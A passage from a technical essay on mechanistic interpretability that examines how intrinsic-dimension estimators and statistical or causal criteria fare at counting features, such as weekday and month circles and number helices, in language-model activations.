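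For an arc that extends 10° each way, the ratio is 0.2%. At 30° it is just under 2%, and for a half circle the exact formulas give 19%. For the full circle, $\theta = \pi$ and both sines vanish, so both variances equal $r^2/2$. With a 5% threshold, local PCA gives one dimension until the arc extends about 49° each way, and two beyond that. With a 20% threshold, it would still give one dimension for a half circle.

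Both answers are correct. A narrow neighbourhood gives the circle's intrinsic dimension, and a wide one gives its embedding dimension. The sum rule needs the intrinsic dimension, so the obvious remedy is to shrink the neighbourhood.

### Noise and clusters

Noise limits how far the neighbourhood can shrink. Suppose each point is displaced at random with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and let $\ell = r\theta$ be half the length of the arc. The variance along the arc is about $\ell^2/3$, so noise across the arc adds $3\sigma^2/\ell^2$ to the ratio. The total is

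$$\frac{\ell^2}{15r^2} + \frac{3\sigma^2}{\ell^2}.$$

The first term grows with the size of the neighbourhood and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when $\ell^2 = \sqrt{45}\,\sigma r$, where it equals about $0.9\,\sigma/r$. With a 5% threshold, the noise must be below about 5.6% of the radius for any neighbourhood to be measured as one-dimensional. If the noise is 1% of the radius, neighbourhoods extending roughly 0.1 to 0.85 radii along the circle all give the correct dimension of one.

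TwoNN has no neighbourhood size to adjust, because the spacing of the data sets its scale. If 1,000 points are spread around a circle of radius 1, with noise of 0.01 in each of 20 directions, neighbours along the circle are about 0.006 apart, but the noise alone separates two points by about 0.06. The noise therefore determines which points are nearest, and the estimate comes out well above 1. With only 20 points, neighbours would be about 0.3 apart and the estimate would be much closer to 1, though it would vary more between samples. In this case, more data makes the estimate worse.

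Facco and colleagues use this effect to find a suitable scale. They repeat the estimate on random subsamples of different sizes and look for a range of sizes over which it stays constant. For 50,000 points on a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions, the estimate levelled off at 2 with subsamples of about 1,000 points and rose with larger ones. For images of the handwritten digit 2, it levelled off at 13.4 with between 300 and 500 images and was higher for the full set of 1,032.

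This works when only the large variations matter. A chemist simulating a molecule can ignore directions in which the atoms barely move. A researcher counting features can't, because a direction with little variation may be noise or a weakly expressed feature. For example, a circle whose radius varies by 1% has local dimension 2 under the sum rule, but neither estimator can distinguish it from a circle of fixed radius with a little noise.

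Clusters can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose the data form two equal clusters whose centres are a distance $L$ apart, and that points within each cluster vary in 20 directions with variance $s^2$. The estimate is 20 in a neighbourhood inside one cluster. In a neighbourhood that contains both clusters, the variance along the line between the centres is $L^2/4 + s^2$. If $L = 10s$, each other direction has 3.8% of that variance, so a threshold of 5% of the largest variance gives one dimension. With more clusters, the estimate from a wide neighbourhood can rise again, because $C$ centres can span up to $C-1$ directions. That estimate reflects how the clusters are arranged, which may have little to do with what varies inside them.

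### Neighbours rarely share an active set

The sum rule assumes that a point's neighbours have the same active set as the point itself. The layer of 10,000 features has about $4 \times 10^{61}$ possible active sets, so randomly drawn neighbours practically never share the point's active set. The estimators still return a number, because every point has nearest neighbours, even if their active sets differ from its own.

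Suppose every input has 20 active features, all at strength 1, so the true local dimension is 0. In a sample of a million inputs, a given input shares three features with about eight others and probably doesn't share four with any. If the features' directions were perpendicular, its squared distance would be 40 to an input that shares no features with it and 34 to one that shares three. But 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, which typically shifts a squared distance by about 1.5 and, among a million inputs, occasionally by as much as 7. The nearest neighbours therefore tend to share one to three features with the input, and their distances from it are almost equal. By a rough calculation, TwoNN would estimate a dimension of about 150. If the strengths varied, the true local dimension would be 20, but the estimate would still come from inputs with mostly different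 features.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, built artificial activations from a dictionary of overlapping directions, with a known number of randomly chosen features active in each. They then applied TwoNN to the differences between pairs of contrasting activations. The estimated dimension should rise with the number of active features, but the rank correlation between the two was only 0.37. The estimate also fell slightly as the dictionary's directions overlapped more (a correlation of −0.12). Bhattarai and Alhanai were studying when one can steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, not testing feature counting, but their results suggest that TwoNN is a poor guide to the number of active features even in data that fit the additive model.

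Real features differ in frequency, but this helps only a little. Suppose 20 features are each present on half of all inputs, and the remaining 9,980 are each present on about 0.1%. The average number of active features is still 20, but two random inputs now share about five of them instead of 0.04. The chance that a second input has the same active set as a typical first one rises from about 1 in $5 \times 10^{62}$ to about 1 in $2 \times 10^{40}$. Neighbours will often have the same common features active, but almost never the same rare ones, which make up most of the total.

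Correlation between features can help much more. In an extreme case, the 10,000 features form 1,000 groups of ten, the features in each group are always active together, and each input activates two groups. This allows only 499,500 possible active sets, so a million inputs would contain each one about twice. Local PCA would need more than ten million inputs to find 21 neighbours with the same active set, which is feasible. The local dimension could still be 20, as long as the strengths within a group vary independently.

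### Do neighbours in a language model share features?

In language, the identity of the current word is an obvious source of correlation. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) measured how it affects the estimates. They took 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each ending in a noun, and recorded the activation at that noun in every layer of Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba. They repeated this with between 1 and 10,000 different nouns, keeping the number of passages fixed.

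Their estimator was Gride, which Denti, Doimo and colleagues developed from TwoNN to cope better with noise (*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, 2021). Gride compares the distances to neighbours further out, here the $k$-th and the $(k/2)$-th. With $n$ nouns, each noun has $10{,}000/n$ passages, and once $k$ reaches that number, the $k$-th neighbour must belong to a different noun. This happens at 625 nouns for $k = 16$ and at about 20 nouns for $k = 512$.

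As nouns were added, the estimate fell until the predicted number of nouns was reached, then rose until it levelled off. This happened for all six values of $k$ and in all eight models tested. Below the predicted number, Gride measures how the activation for one word varies with context, and above it, how different words are arranged.

The number of passages per word can reverse a comparison of local dimension. At $k = 128$, nouns from ordinary text had a clearly higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. But the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns, with about four passages each, and only about 43 prepositions, with over 200 passages each. Most of a noun's 128 neighbours were therefore other nouns, while a preposition's neighbours could all be occurrences of the same preposition. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, prepositions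 had the higher dimension.

They also checked directly whether neighbours share a word, looking at as many neighbours of each passage as there were other passages with the same word. Nearly all of these neighbours had the same word in early and middle layers, but in the last layers the share fell to between 20% and 40% when the sample contained many nouns. Neighbours in a real layer are therefore much more alike than in the random model above, at least before the last layers.

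However, passages that share a word can still have different active sets. Each passage has its own three sentences of context before the one that ends in the noun, so features of the topic, syntax or author's style can differ between two uses of "bank". Even within a single word's cluster, the estimate mixes changes in the strength of shared features with the appearance and disappearance of others, so Osman and colleagues' figures can't be read as counts of features. To match the sum rule's conditions more closely, a study would also have to hold most of the context fixed, which would leave few natural passages to work with.

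### Other measurements inside language models

*Less is More* (2025) reports some of the most clearly local estimates. It takes 60,000 token activations from 7,000 texts and applies TwoNN within the 128 nearest neighbours of each activation. In the last layer of BERT, an older language model with 768 dimensions per layer, the mean estimate was 9.94. It fell to about 7.25 after one round of training to recognise emotions in dialogue, then rose to about 8 as the model began to overfit.

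According to the paper, the absolute value of the local dimension depends on the sample size and the neighbourhood size, and only changes from a starting value are meaningful. The estimates therefore don't show that about ten features are active at a time or that training removed three of them. The changes do seem informative. When a related model, RoBERTa, was trained further on one set of dialogues, its local dimension fell markedly on held-out dialogues from that set and hardly changed on Wikipedia or Reddit text. Such a fall could mean that fewer features are active, that some features vary less, or that similar inputs have moved closer together.

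Schulte applied Gride to 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models, although intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. They rose because distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moved their ratios towards 1. The estimates closely followed a global measure of how evenly the variance is spread over all directions of the activation space.

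Schulte also shows that the true dimension is zero in every layer under the strictest definition. There are only countably many finite sequences of tokens, so a language model's activations form a countable set, which has dimension zero. No estimator that works at a finite distance could track that value. A rise in a finite-scale estimate doesn't have to be an error, though, since a layer that amplifies a weak feature tenfold can make its variation visible for the first time. The estimates may describe something real about a layer at a particular scale, but they don't measure the quantity in the sum rule, and a rise from one layer to the next isn't evidence that more features are active.

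Some uses of local dimension don't require a count. For example, *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses TwoNN estimates for each layer of two Gemma 2 models to help predict how SAE error changes with dictionary size.

### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

A language model first converts each token to a fixed vector, called its embedding, that doesn't depend on context. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether these vectors lie on a manifold, a smooth surface of constant dimension. They counted the tokens within a radius $r$ of a given token and plotted the count against $r$ on logarithmic scales. On a $d$-dimensional manifold with little curvature, the count grows as $r^d$, so the plot is a straight line of slope $d$. A significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold. They also tested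 for a looser structure, in which the slope can fall but not rise as the radius grows.

All four models tested (GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B) had tokens that failed the manifold test, and all but Pythia also had tokens that failed the looser test. The local dimension varied greatly from token to token. If that variation is real, no single local dimension describes the vocabulary, and an average over tokens hides most of the structure.

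Much of it probably isn't real. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, traced the highest values to a group of unusually short vectors near the origin. Two ordinary vectors of length $\rho$ that point in nearly perpendicular directions are about $1.4\rho$ apart, but each is only about $\rho$ from a very short vector. The two nearest neighbours of an ordinary token are then both short vectors at almost the same distance, so the ratio is close to 1 and TwoNN returns a high dimension. Removing the shortest tenth of the vectors had a large effect in some models and almost none in others:

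| Model | TwoNN, all tokens | TwoNN, shortest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 11 |
| Pythia-160M | 14 | 8.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 16 | 9.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 40 | 17 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 294 | 42 |

Removing a random tenth of the vectors instead left the estimates about the same or slightly higher. An estimator based on five neighbours gave a similar result. On the full vocabulary, its estimate rose from 27 for the 160-million-parameter Pythia to 122 for the 12-billion-parameter one, a rise that earlier researchers had taken as a real effect of model size. Without the short vectors, the estimate stayed between about 10 and 17 at every size.

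Removing the short vectors doesn't change GPT-2's overall figure in the table, but it does change the estimates for individual tokens. Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' method on 4,000 of GPT-2's tokens and found a median local dimension of 507 at small radii, which fell to 41 without the short vectors. The formal manifold test flagged three of the 4,000 tokens before the removal and two after. The short vectors explain the very high dimensions but not the few tokens that fail the test.

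The same distortion could affect deeper layers. In the layer of 10,000 features, the number of active features varies between inputs, and about three in a million inputs would have three or fewer active features. If every active feature has strength 1 and the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, the squared distance from a typical input to one of these sparse inputs is about 23, compared with 40 to another typical input. Those few sparse inputs would be the nearest neighbours of almost every other input in the sample. Scaling all vectors to the same length removed most of the inflation in Quemy's tables, but in a hidden layer it would also discard any information in their length.

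Even a corrected figure for token embeddings isn't a count of features. Each token has a single vector, so the table contains no repeated examples of the same set of active features at different strengths. A token's neighbours are other tokens, so the estimate describes how the vocabulary is arranged around that token. Consistent with this reading, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that tokens with a low local dimension had neighbours related in meaning, while tokens with a higher one had neighbours with only superficial similarities, such as starting with the same letter.

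## When is a multidimensional structure one feature rather than several?

A researcher who measured local dimension perfectly still wouldn't know how to group the dimensions into features. Two dimensions could come from one circle of varying radius or from two rays. Twelve months arranged in a circle could be one feature with twelve values, or twelve features whose directions happen to form a circle. The choice can greatly change the total. In the layer of 10,000 features, 1,000 were circles. If each circle were instead twelve features, the layer would have 21,000 features, although every activation would be the same.

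### A statistical criterion

Engels and colleagues proposed a definition that depends only on how a feature's values are distributed. Take a feature with values $f$ in a subspace of $d$ dimensions, and consider only the inputs on which it is active. Then rotate and shift the subspace, and divide its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$:

$$Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}.$$

Engels and colleagues call the feature reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ give the distribution at least one of these properties:

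- It is separable, meaning that $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
- It is a mixture of two parts that don't overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions because $b$ is always zero there. In symbols, $p(a,b) = w\,p_0(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_1(a,b)$, where $w$ is the share of inputs in the flatter part and $\delta(b)$ puts all of that share at $b = 0$.

The separability condition rules out pairs of properties that often occur together but don't describe the same thing. The mixture condition rules out collections of properties that occur at different times. A feature is irreducible if no combination of rotation and shift makes it satisfy either condition.

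Real activations rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each with a number. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing $a$ provides about $b$, and the minimum is over all rotations. It is zero if some rotation makes the two parts independent. The ε-mixture index is

$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

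Here $v \cdot f + c$ is a point's position along some axis, with zero placed anywhere on that axis. $M_\varepsilon$ is therefore the largest share of points that a thin band across the space can contain. A feature is likely irreducible if it has a high $S$ and a low $M_\varepsilon$. For two-dimensional data, Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 rotation angles to find $S$ and used gradient descent to find the band containing the most points, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

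### Latitude, dog breeds and days

Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of place names as an example of a separable pair. If the two are independent, $S$ is zero and they count as two features, even though every place has both. In practice they would be only roughly independent. For example, nearly all the land at 50° south is in South America, so knowing that a place is at that latitude narrows down its longitude a lot. This would put $S$ somewhat above zero, and the researcher would have to decide whether it was close enough to zero to count them as two features.

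Their example of a mixture is a one-hot code for dog breeds, which gives each breed its own axis. With ten equally common breeds, 90% of dogs are at exactly zero on the poodle axis. Because a thin band around zero contains so many of the points, the code counts as a collection of separate features.

The days of the week come out differently if they are seven equally likely points, evenly spaced on a circle. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so a thin band covers only two of the seven days. The coordinates are also strongly dependent. At the most favourable rotation, one coordinate still provides 1.95 bits about the other, out of the 2.81 bits needed to specify a day. Other numbers of points give different values:

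| Evenly spaced points on a circle | Largest share in one band, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Mutual information at the best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0 bits |
| 7 | 29% | 1.95 bits |
| 12 | 25% | 1.58 bits |
| Full circle | 22% | infinite without noise |

The first row is a problem for the criterion. Four evenly spaced points on a circle are the corners of a square. If we rotate the square so that its sides line up with the axes, each coordinate takes two values independently of the other. Four evenly spaced seasons would therefore count as two binary features, while seven evenly spaced days would count as one circular feature, although nothing about seasons seems to justify the difference.

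The strict definition also makes the days of the week reducible, contrary to expectation. A line through two of the seven points contains 2/7 of the distribution, so seven exact points are a mixture with $w = 2/7$. They look irreducible only because 29% is a low mixture index. A full circle has a similar index, 22%, so the index does little to distinguish seven separate points from a continuous ring.

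### Rankings in GPT-2

Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents from a middle layer of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters with similar directions. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its latents alone, computed both indices on the planes spanned by neighbouring pairs of principal components, and averaged the results. They then ranked the clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\varepsilon)$. The cluster for the days of the week ranked 9th, the one for the years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for the months 28th.

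The researchers had already picked out these three clusters by eye, after looking at about 500. The ranking therefore shows that the indices broadly match human judgement, but it isn't an independent discovery of the circles. The ranking also depends on how the two indices are combined. When Engels and colleagues ranked the clusters on each index separately and scored each cluster by its better rank, the days and years moved slightly, to 8th and 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

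They acknowledge that the measures give a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility, and they set no threshold above which a cluster counts as one feature. They also don't know whether the other high-scoring clusters are multidimensional features that nobody has interpreted yet. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found circles for days and months but no other clearly irreducible features.

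Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the structures for days, months and years as cones rather than flat circles. The circle usually appears in the second and third principal components, while the first tracks how strongly the feature is expressed, and the radius grows with that strength. Under the sum rule, a cone adds two to the local dimension, as a flat circle of varying radius does, but it occupies three directions rather than two.

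### Swapping days inside a model

We can also test whether the model uses the structure as a unit. Engels and colleagues did this with questions such as what day is two days from Monday, or what month is four months from January. Of 49 questions about days and 144 about months, Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, although it has circles for both, so a model can evidently have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

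The researchers then intervened on the activation at the token for the starting day. They first reduced the activations to their five leading principal components. Within those, they trained a linear map, the circular probe, to predict the day's position on a circle:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ numbers the days from 0 to 6. For months the divisor is 12. To change Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point in the plane of the probe and set everything outside that plane to its average over all questions. They measured how far this shifted the model's preference from the original answer to the answer for the new day.

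The first of three baselines replaced the whole activation with the activation from a question about the new day, which should give the largest possible effect. The second replaced only the five principal components, and the third replaced the whole activation with an average. In early layers, changing the circle worked almost as well as the first baseline, especially for days, and usually better than replacing the five components. The effect fell off at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token of the question.

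Clustering SAE latents had already identified a plane for the days in layer 8 of Mistral, and interventions in that plane were nearly as effective as those in the probe's plane. The result therefore doesn't depend on training a probe to look for a circle within these questions. Interventions in the SAE plane were also more robust, since it still changed the model's answers when the researchers applied both layer 8 planes to layer 6, while the ordinary probe's plane had practically no effect there.

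This is strong evidence that the plane encodes the day and that later layers read it from there, but weaker evidence that the model calculates with the circle. The swap would work even if later layers only distinguished seven points, which they could do if the points were arranged differently. The experiments also changed both coordinates together, so they don't show whether each has a separate role.

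Engels and colleagues considered a causal definition of reducibility that would address this last point. It starts from the smallest subspace whose contents determine the model's answer. The subspace is reducible if it splits into two parts that can pass through the rest of the model separately, and the sum of the two outputs still gives the right answer. They chose the statistical definition instead because the causal one needs a particular set of questions, which rules out using it to search a model for unknown features.

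### Fourteen months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents the number 14 when it works out which month is six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6, and only later converts the sum to February. If it instead turned August's point halfway round a circle, it would arrive at February without representing 14.

The researchers used an optimisation method to find small subspaces, of up to 16 dimensions, that carry a particular quantity such as the starting month. They tested each subspace by copying its contents from one question to another and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. At the final token, the starting month and the number of months to add were both present just before the main computation in layer 18. Immediately afterwards, the starting month was much harder to manipulate and the answer had appeared.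 Questions about days, hours and ordinary sums showed the same pattern.

In the most telling experiments, Feucht and colleagues copied the contents of the answer's subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer February. It did so about as often as it answers month questions correctly without intervention. Copying from a month question into an addition problem made the model output the month question's sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Two month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but they produced different numbers when copied into an addition problem, a difference that a point on a circle of twelve months couldn't represent.

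The model even computes sums that it often fails to convert to the right month. It often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63% of the interventions using such questions, the copied result was the correct sum, which is 30 in this example.

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circles themselves and found one for the starting month or day at its own token throughout the model. At the final token, a circle for the answer didn't appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model computes the sum. Engels and colleagues had found a similar late circle in Mistral and suggested that the model might be calculating with it. In Llama 3.1, at least, the circle seems to appear too late for that.

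The two sets of experiments are compatible. The early circle can store which month the question mentions, and later layers can read the month from it and convert it to a number. But the addition then doesn't use the circle's geometry, which removes one reason for calling the circle a single unit of computation. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition questions in one model, and they didn't work out how the model gets from 14 to February. A model might still use the circle to answer which of two months is closer to a third.

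### Circles from word statistics

If the model doesn't need a circle for arithmetic, it may have one because of how months occur in text. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, three pairs of correlated features represented in two dimensions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. Six independent features don't form a hexagon, so correlation alone can arrange one-dimensional features in an orderly pattern.

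Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that this can produce a circle of months. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia, then trained a network to compress each chunk's list into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct the list from them. Each word is a separate input with its own direction, so the months are twelve features by construction. But when these twelve directions are projected onto their first two principal components, the months form a circle in calendar order.

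The explanation relies on January appearing near December and February more often than near August. If two features overlap, activating one partly activates the other. The network usually has to suppress this error, but the overlap helps when the two features tend to occur together. For instance, the direction for "Christmas" overlaps with the one for "December", so the presence of "December" makes the network more confident of "Christmas", often correctly. If a chunk of text mentions every month, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel. Arranging the months in a circle lets the network reuse what they share.

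Whether the circle forms depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on twelve artificial features with the same kind of cyclic correlation. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The circle of real months also disappeared in wider networks, at a smaller width than the ordered arrangement of the first ten Roman numerals did.

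A problem with the statistical criterion is that its count can change with the amount of space the network gives a property, even when the property itself stays the same. Suppose exactly one of the twelve months is active at a time. If the network gives each month its own perpendicular direction, a band around zero on the January axis contains eleven of the twelve points, or 92%, and the months count as twelve features. If the network packs the same twelve months into a plane, the best band contains three of the points, or 25%, and the months count as one irreducible feature.

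However, the months in the Wikipedia network don't lie in a plane. A linear readout recovered which months were present with an $R^2$ of 0.98. A linear readout from only two dimensions could hardly do that for twelve words that can appear in any combination, so the directions must extend into dimensions that a two-dimensional plot leaves out. "Twelve features in a plane" is the extreme case of this reading.

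Correlation can't explain every circle, because networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) form circles even when the training data pair the numbers evenly and so contain no correlations. Prieto and colleagues call the sine and cosine in such a network value-coding features, because each represents a quantity, as opposed to presence-coding features, which indicate whether something, such as a particular word, is present. When they kept only the sines and cosines in a modular addition network and replaced everything else with averages, the network still got 94% of answers right. Removing only the sines and cosines reduced its accuracy to 3%.

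Prieto and colleagues propose asking whether an arrangement matches how its members occur together. The months pass this test for a circle based on correlations, but the numbers in modular addition don't. A match doesn't rule out that a language model also uses the circle as a quantity, and they leave distinguishing the two cases in complex models to future work.

### Twelve words or one season?

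The statistical explanation doesn't necessarily favour counting twelve features. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from a symmetry: how often two months occur together depends, to a good approximation, only on how far apart they are in the year. Simple word-embedding models learn from exactly these co-occurrences, and the symmetry forces their embeddings to be made of waves. If $x$ runs from −1 to 1 over the year, the coordinates of a month are

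$$a_1\cos \pi x,\quad a_1\sin \pi x,\quad a_2\cos 2\pi x,\quad a_2 \sin 2\pi x,\quad \dots$$

When co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, as it roughly does in Wikipedia, the sizes of the waves for a large number of words are

$$a_n \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is larger if the fall is slower. The wave that completes one cycle a year is the largest, and its sine and cosine trace out the circle. The faster waves add ripples like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count. They aren't negligible. For twelve months, the model puts at most about 63% of the variance in the plane of the circle, whatever the value of $\sigma$.

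Karkada and colleagues then removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, which should have eliminated the circle if it came only from how months appear with each other. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out "May" because it has another meaning.) The information came from other seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse, so a month's position can be inferred from how often it occurs with such words. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover their order, but adding number words wasn't.

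The proof treats the time of year as a hidden variable that affects the whole vocabulary, with each word more likely to appear near a particular season. When many words are seasonal, removing a few entries does not disturb the resulting pattern. Engels and colleagues' clusters show something similar in Mistral, where "winter" falls between December and January on the month circle.

On this account, the twelve month names are among many words that carry one underlying property, the time of year. That seems closer to one feature than to twelve. But the time of year is a property of the text, and a model could learn the resulting geometry without using the time of year as a variable. Karkada and colleagues prove their results for word embeddings and find matching geometry in large language models. This explains where the circle comes from, but not how later layers use it.

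### Continuity

Chris Olah offers another way to decide in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He argues that in a linear representation, features must combine by addition and a feature's vector must scale up as the feature gets stronger, but each feature doesn't need to have a single direction. A multidimensional feature can meet both conditions. Each point on its manifold then belongs to a ray from the origin. Moving along the ray changes only the feature's strength, and changing its meaning requires moving at an angle to the ray.

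A circle around the origin fits this description, and so does the cone that Engels and colleagues found. But every ray on the cone also qualifies as a one-dimensional feature, so a circle is equivalent to an infinite family of one-dimensional features, none of which is special. Olah suggests that it is more natural to speak of a single feature if the representation is continuous. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for one feature rather than seven that activate one at a time. He also asks whether a particular set of directions is an especially natural way to describe the manifold, which would favour several features.

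Olah presents the definition as tentative, but continuity has an advantage over the mixture index, which barely distinguishes seven points from a ring. Testing for continuity means examining the arcs between the days, where *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found little sign of intermediate meanings.

### One number, several circles

Numbers show how far the criteria can diverge. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent a number as a generalised helix. An ordinary helix combines a straight line with a circle, and this one has several circles with different periods. On a circle of period $T$, the number $n$ has the coordinates

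$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right),$$

so numbers that differ by a multiple of $T$ share a point. Feucht and colleagues recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in Llama 3.1. The circle of period 2 has only two points and a single direction, which separates even numbers from odd ones.

If the numbers from 0 to 99 are equally likely, their remainders after division by 2 and by 5 are independent, because each of the ten possible combinations occurs exactly ten times. The three-dimensional structure made of the circles for these two remainders therefore has a separability index of zero. According to the criterion, it is two features, even though both remainders come from the same number.

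With the circle of period 10 included, the combined structure no longer splits into independent parts under any rotation, because a number's last digit determines both remainders and the new circle therefore depends on each of the others. The structure still looks like a mixture, because half of all numbers are even and a thin band across the even–odd direction contains all the even ones. The result depends on which circles the researcher includes and which index they rely on.

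Whether the circles are independent also depends on which numbers occur. If only the numbers 0 to 4 occur, the remainder after division by 5 is the number itself, so it determines whether the number is even, and the first two circles are no longer independent. Real text contains more small numbers and round numbers than a uniform sample, so the index for a real model would be above zero.

Decimal notation raises the same difficulty. From 0 to 99, the tens and units digits are independent, but few people would say that the digits of 47 represent two unrelated properties. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the helix to decimal digits, which also repeat with periods of 10, 100 and so on. They suggest that models use several periods for accuracy, much as people calculate with digits instead of sliding along a ruler.

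Causal evidence supports both answers. Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition in layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's total. The neurons form groups with different periods, and the groups write to perpendicular directions. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is even or odd. When the researchers switched off only these two neurons, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Parity therefore has its own small mechanism that can be disturbed separately, which suggests that it is a separate feature. But the values for all the relevant periods must match the same number to give an answer. When Feucht and colleagues steered the model towards a different sum, they changed several circles together, each to its position for that sum.

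We can't use local dimension to determine whether the helix is one feature for the number or several features, one for each period. The helix has a single coordinate, like Haiku's character-count curve, so it contributes the same amount to the local dimension either way.

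## Is the weekday circle a continuous feature or seven separate states?

The sum rule assumes that an activation can move along a feature's curve in arbitrarily small steps, but there are only seven days of the week. If a model never produces activations between Monday and Tuesday, a Monday activation has no close neighbours along the circle, and its angle adds nothing to the local dimension. Its magnitude can still vary, which adds one dimension.

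The table lists the four possibilities. The last two columns show the totals that the division and the subspace count would give for the layer of 10,000 features if all 1,000 of its circles were of the given kind. The patches for the ring of fixed magnitude are again 10° wide.

| Reading of the weekday circle | Adds to local dimension | Total by division | Total by counting subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
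| Seven fixed points | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Seven points of varying magnitude | 1 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| Continuous ring of fixed magnitude | 1 | 10,000 | 27,000 |
| Continuous ring of varying magnitude | 2 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

In the second row, each day has its own line through the centre of the circle, so counting subspaces gives seven lines per circle and the division gives the correct total. In the last row, only the subspace count is correct. A researcher who doesn't know whether the ring is continuous therefore can't tell which method to trust.

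### Evidence for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues found that the activations for plain weekday names cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring days. To see whether other inputs would fall between the corners, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the activations from layer 30 of 32 onto the two leading principal components of the plain weekday activations. The early phrases moved towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next, and "morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. One would expect this if the angle encoded time continuously, but a projection doesn't show that the model uses the shift.

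Another experiment moved early-layer activations to a grid of points across the plane, out to twice the circle's radius, and recorded which day the model then ranked highest as its answer. The top-ranked day depended on the point's angle around the circle. But this answer is always one of seven days, so the plane would divide into sectors whether or not the model distinguished points within a sector.

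In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested the arcs by steering the model's activations along them. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the final token in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each of the seven answers and fitted a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages. They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

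When Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model along the activation curve, probability shifted steadily from each day to the next, so a path from Monday to Thursday passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they steered in straight lines, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Steering along the curve also kept the outputs closer to the model's ordinary ones, which they measured by fitting a second curve through the average output probabilities for the seven answers. The mean distance from that second curve, where zero is a perfect match, was 0.34 for steering along the activation curve and 0.93 for steering in straight lines. Distances between days along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99.

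They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the output follow its own curve. The resulting path stayed closer to the activation curve than a straight line did (an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42).

These results show that the curve is a better path between days than a straight line, but they are weaker evidence about what lies on the curve between the days. Both curves are splines through seven averages. The correlation is computed from only 21 pairs of days, and two rings with the same order and roughly even spacing would correlate almost perfectly, whatever lay between the days.

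### Sensitivity around the ring

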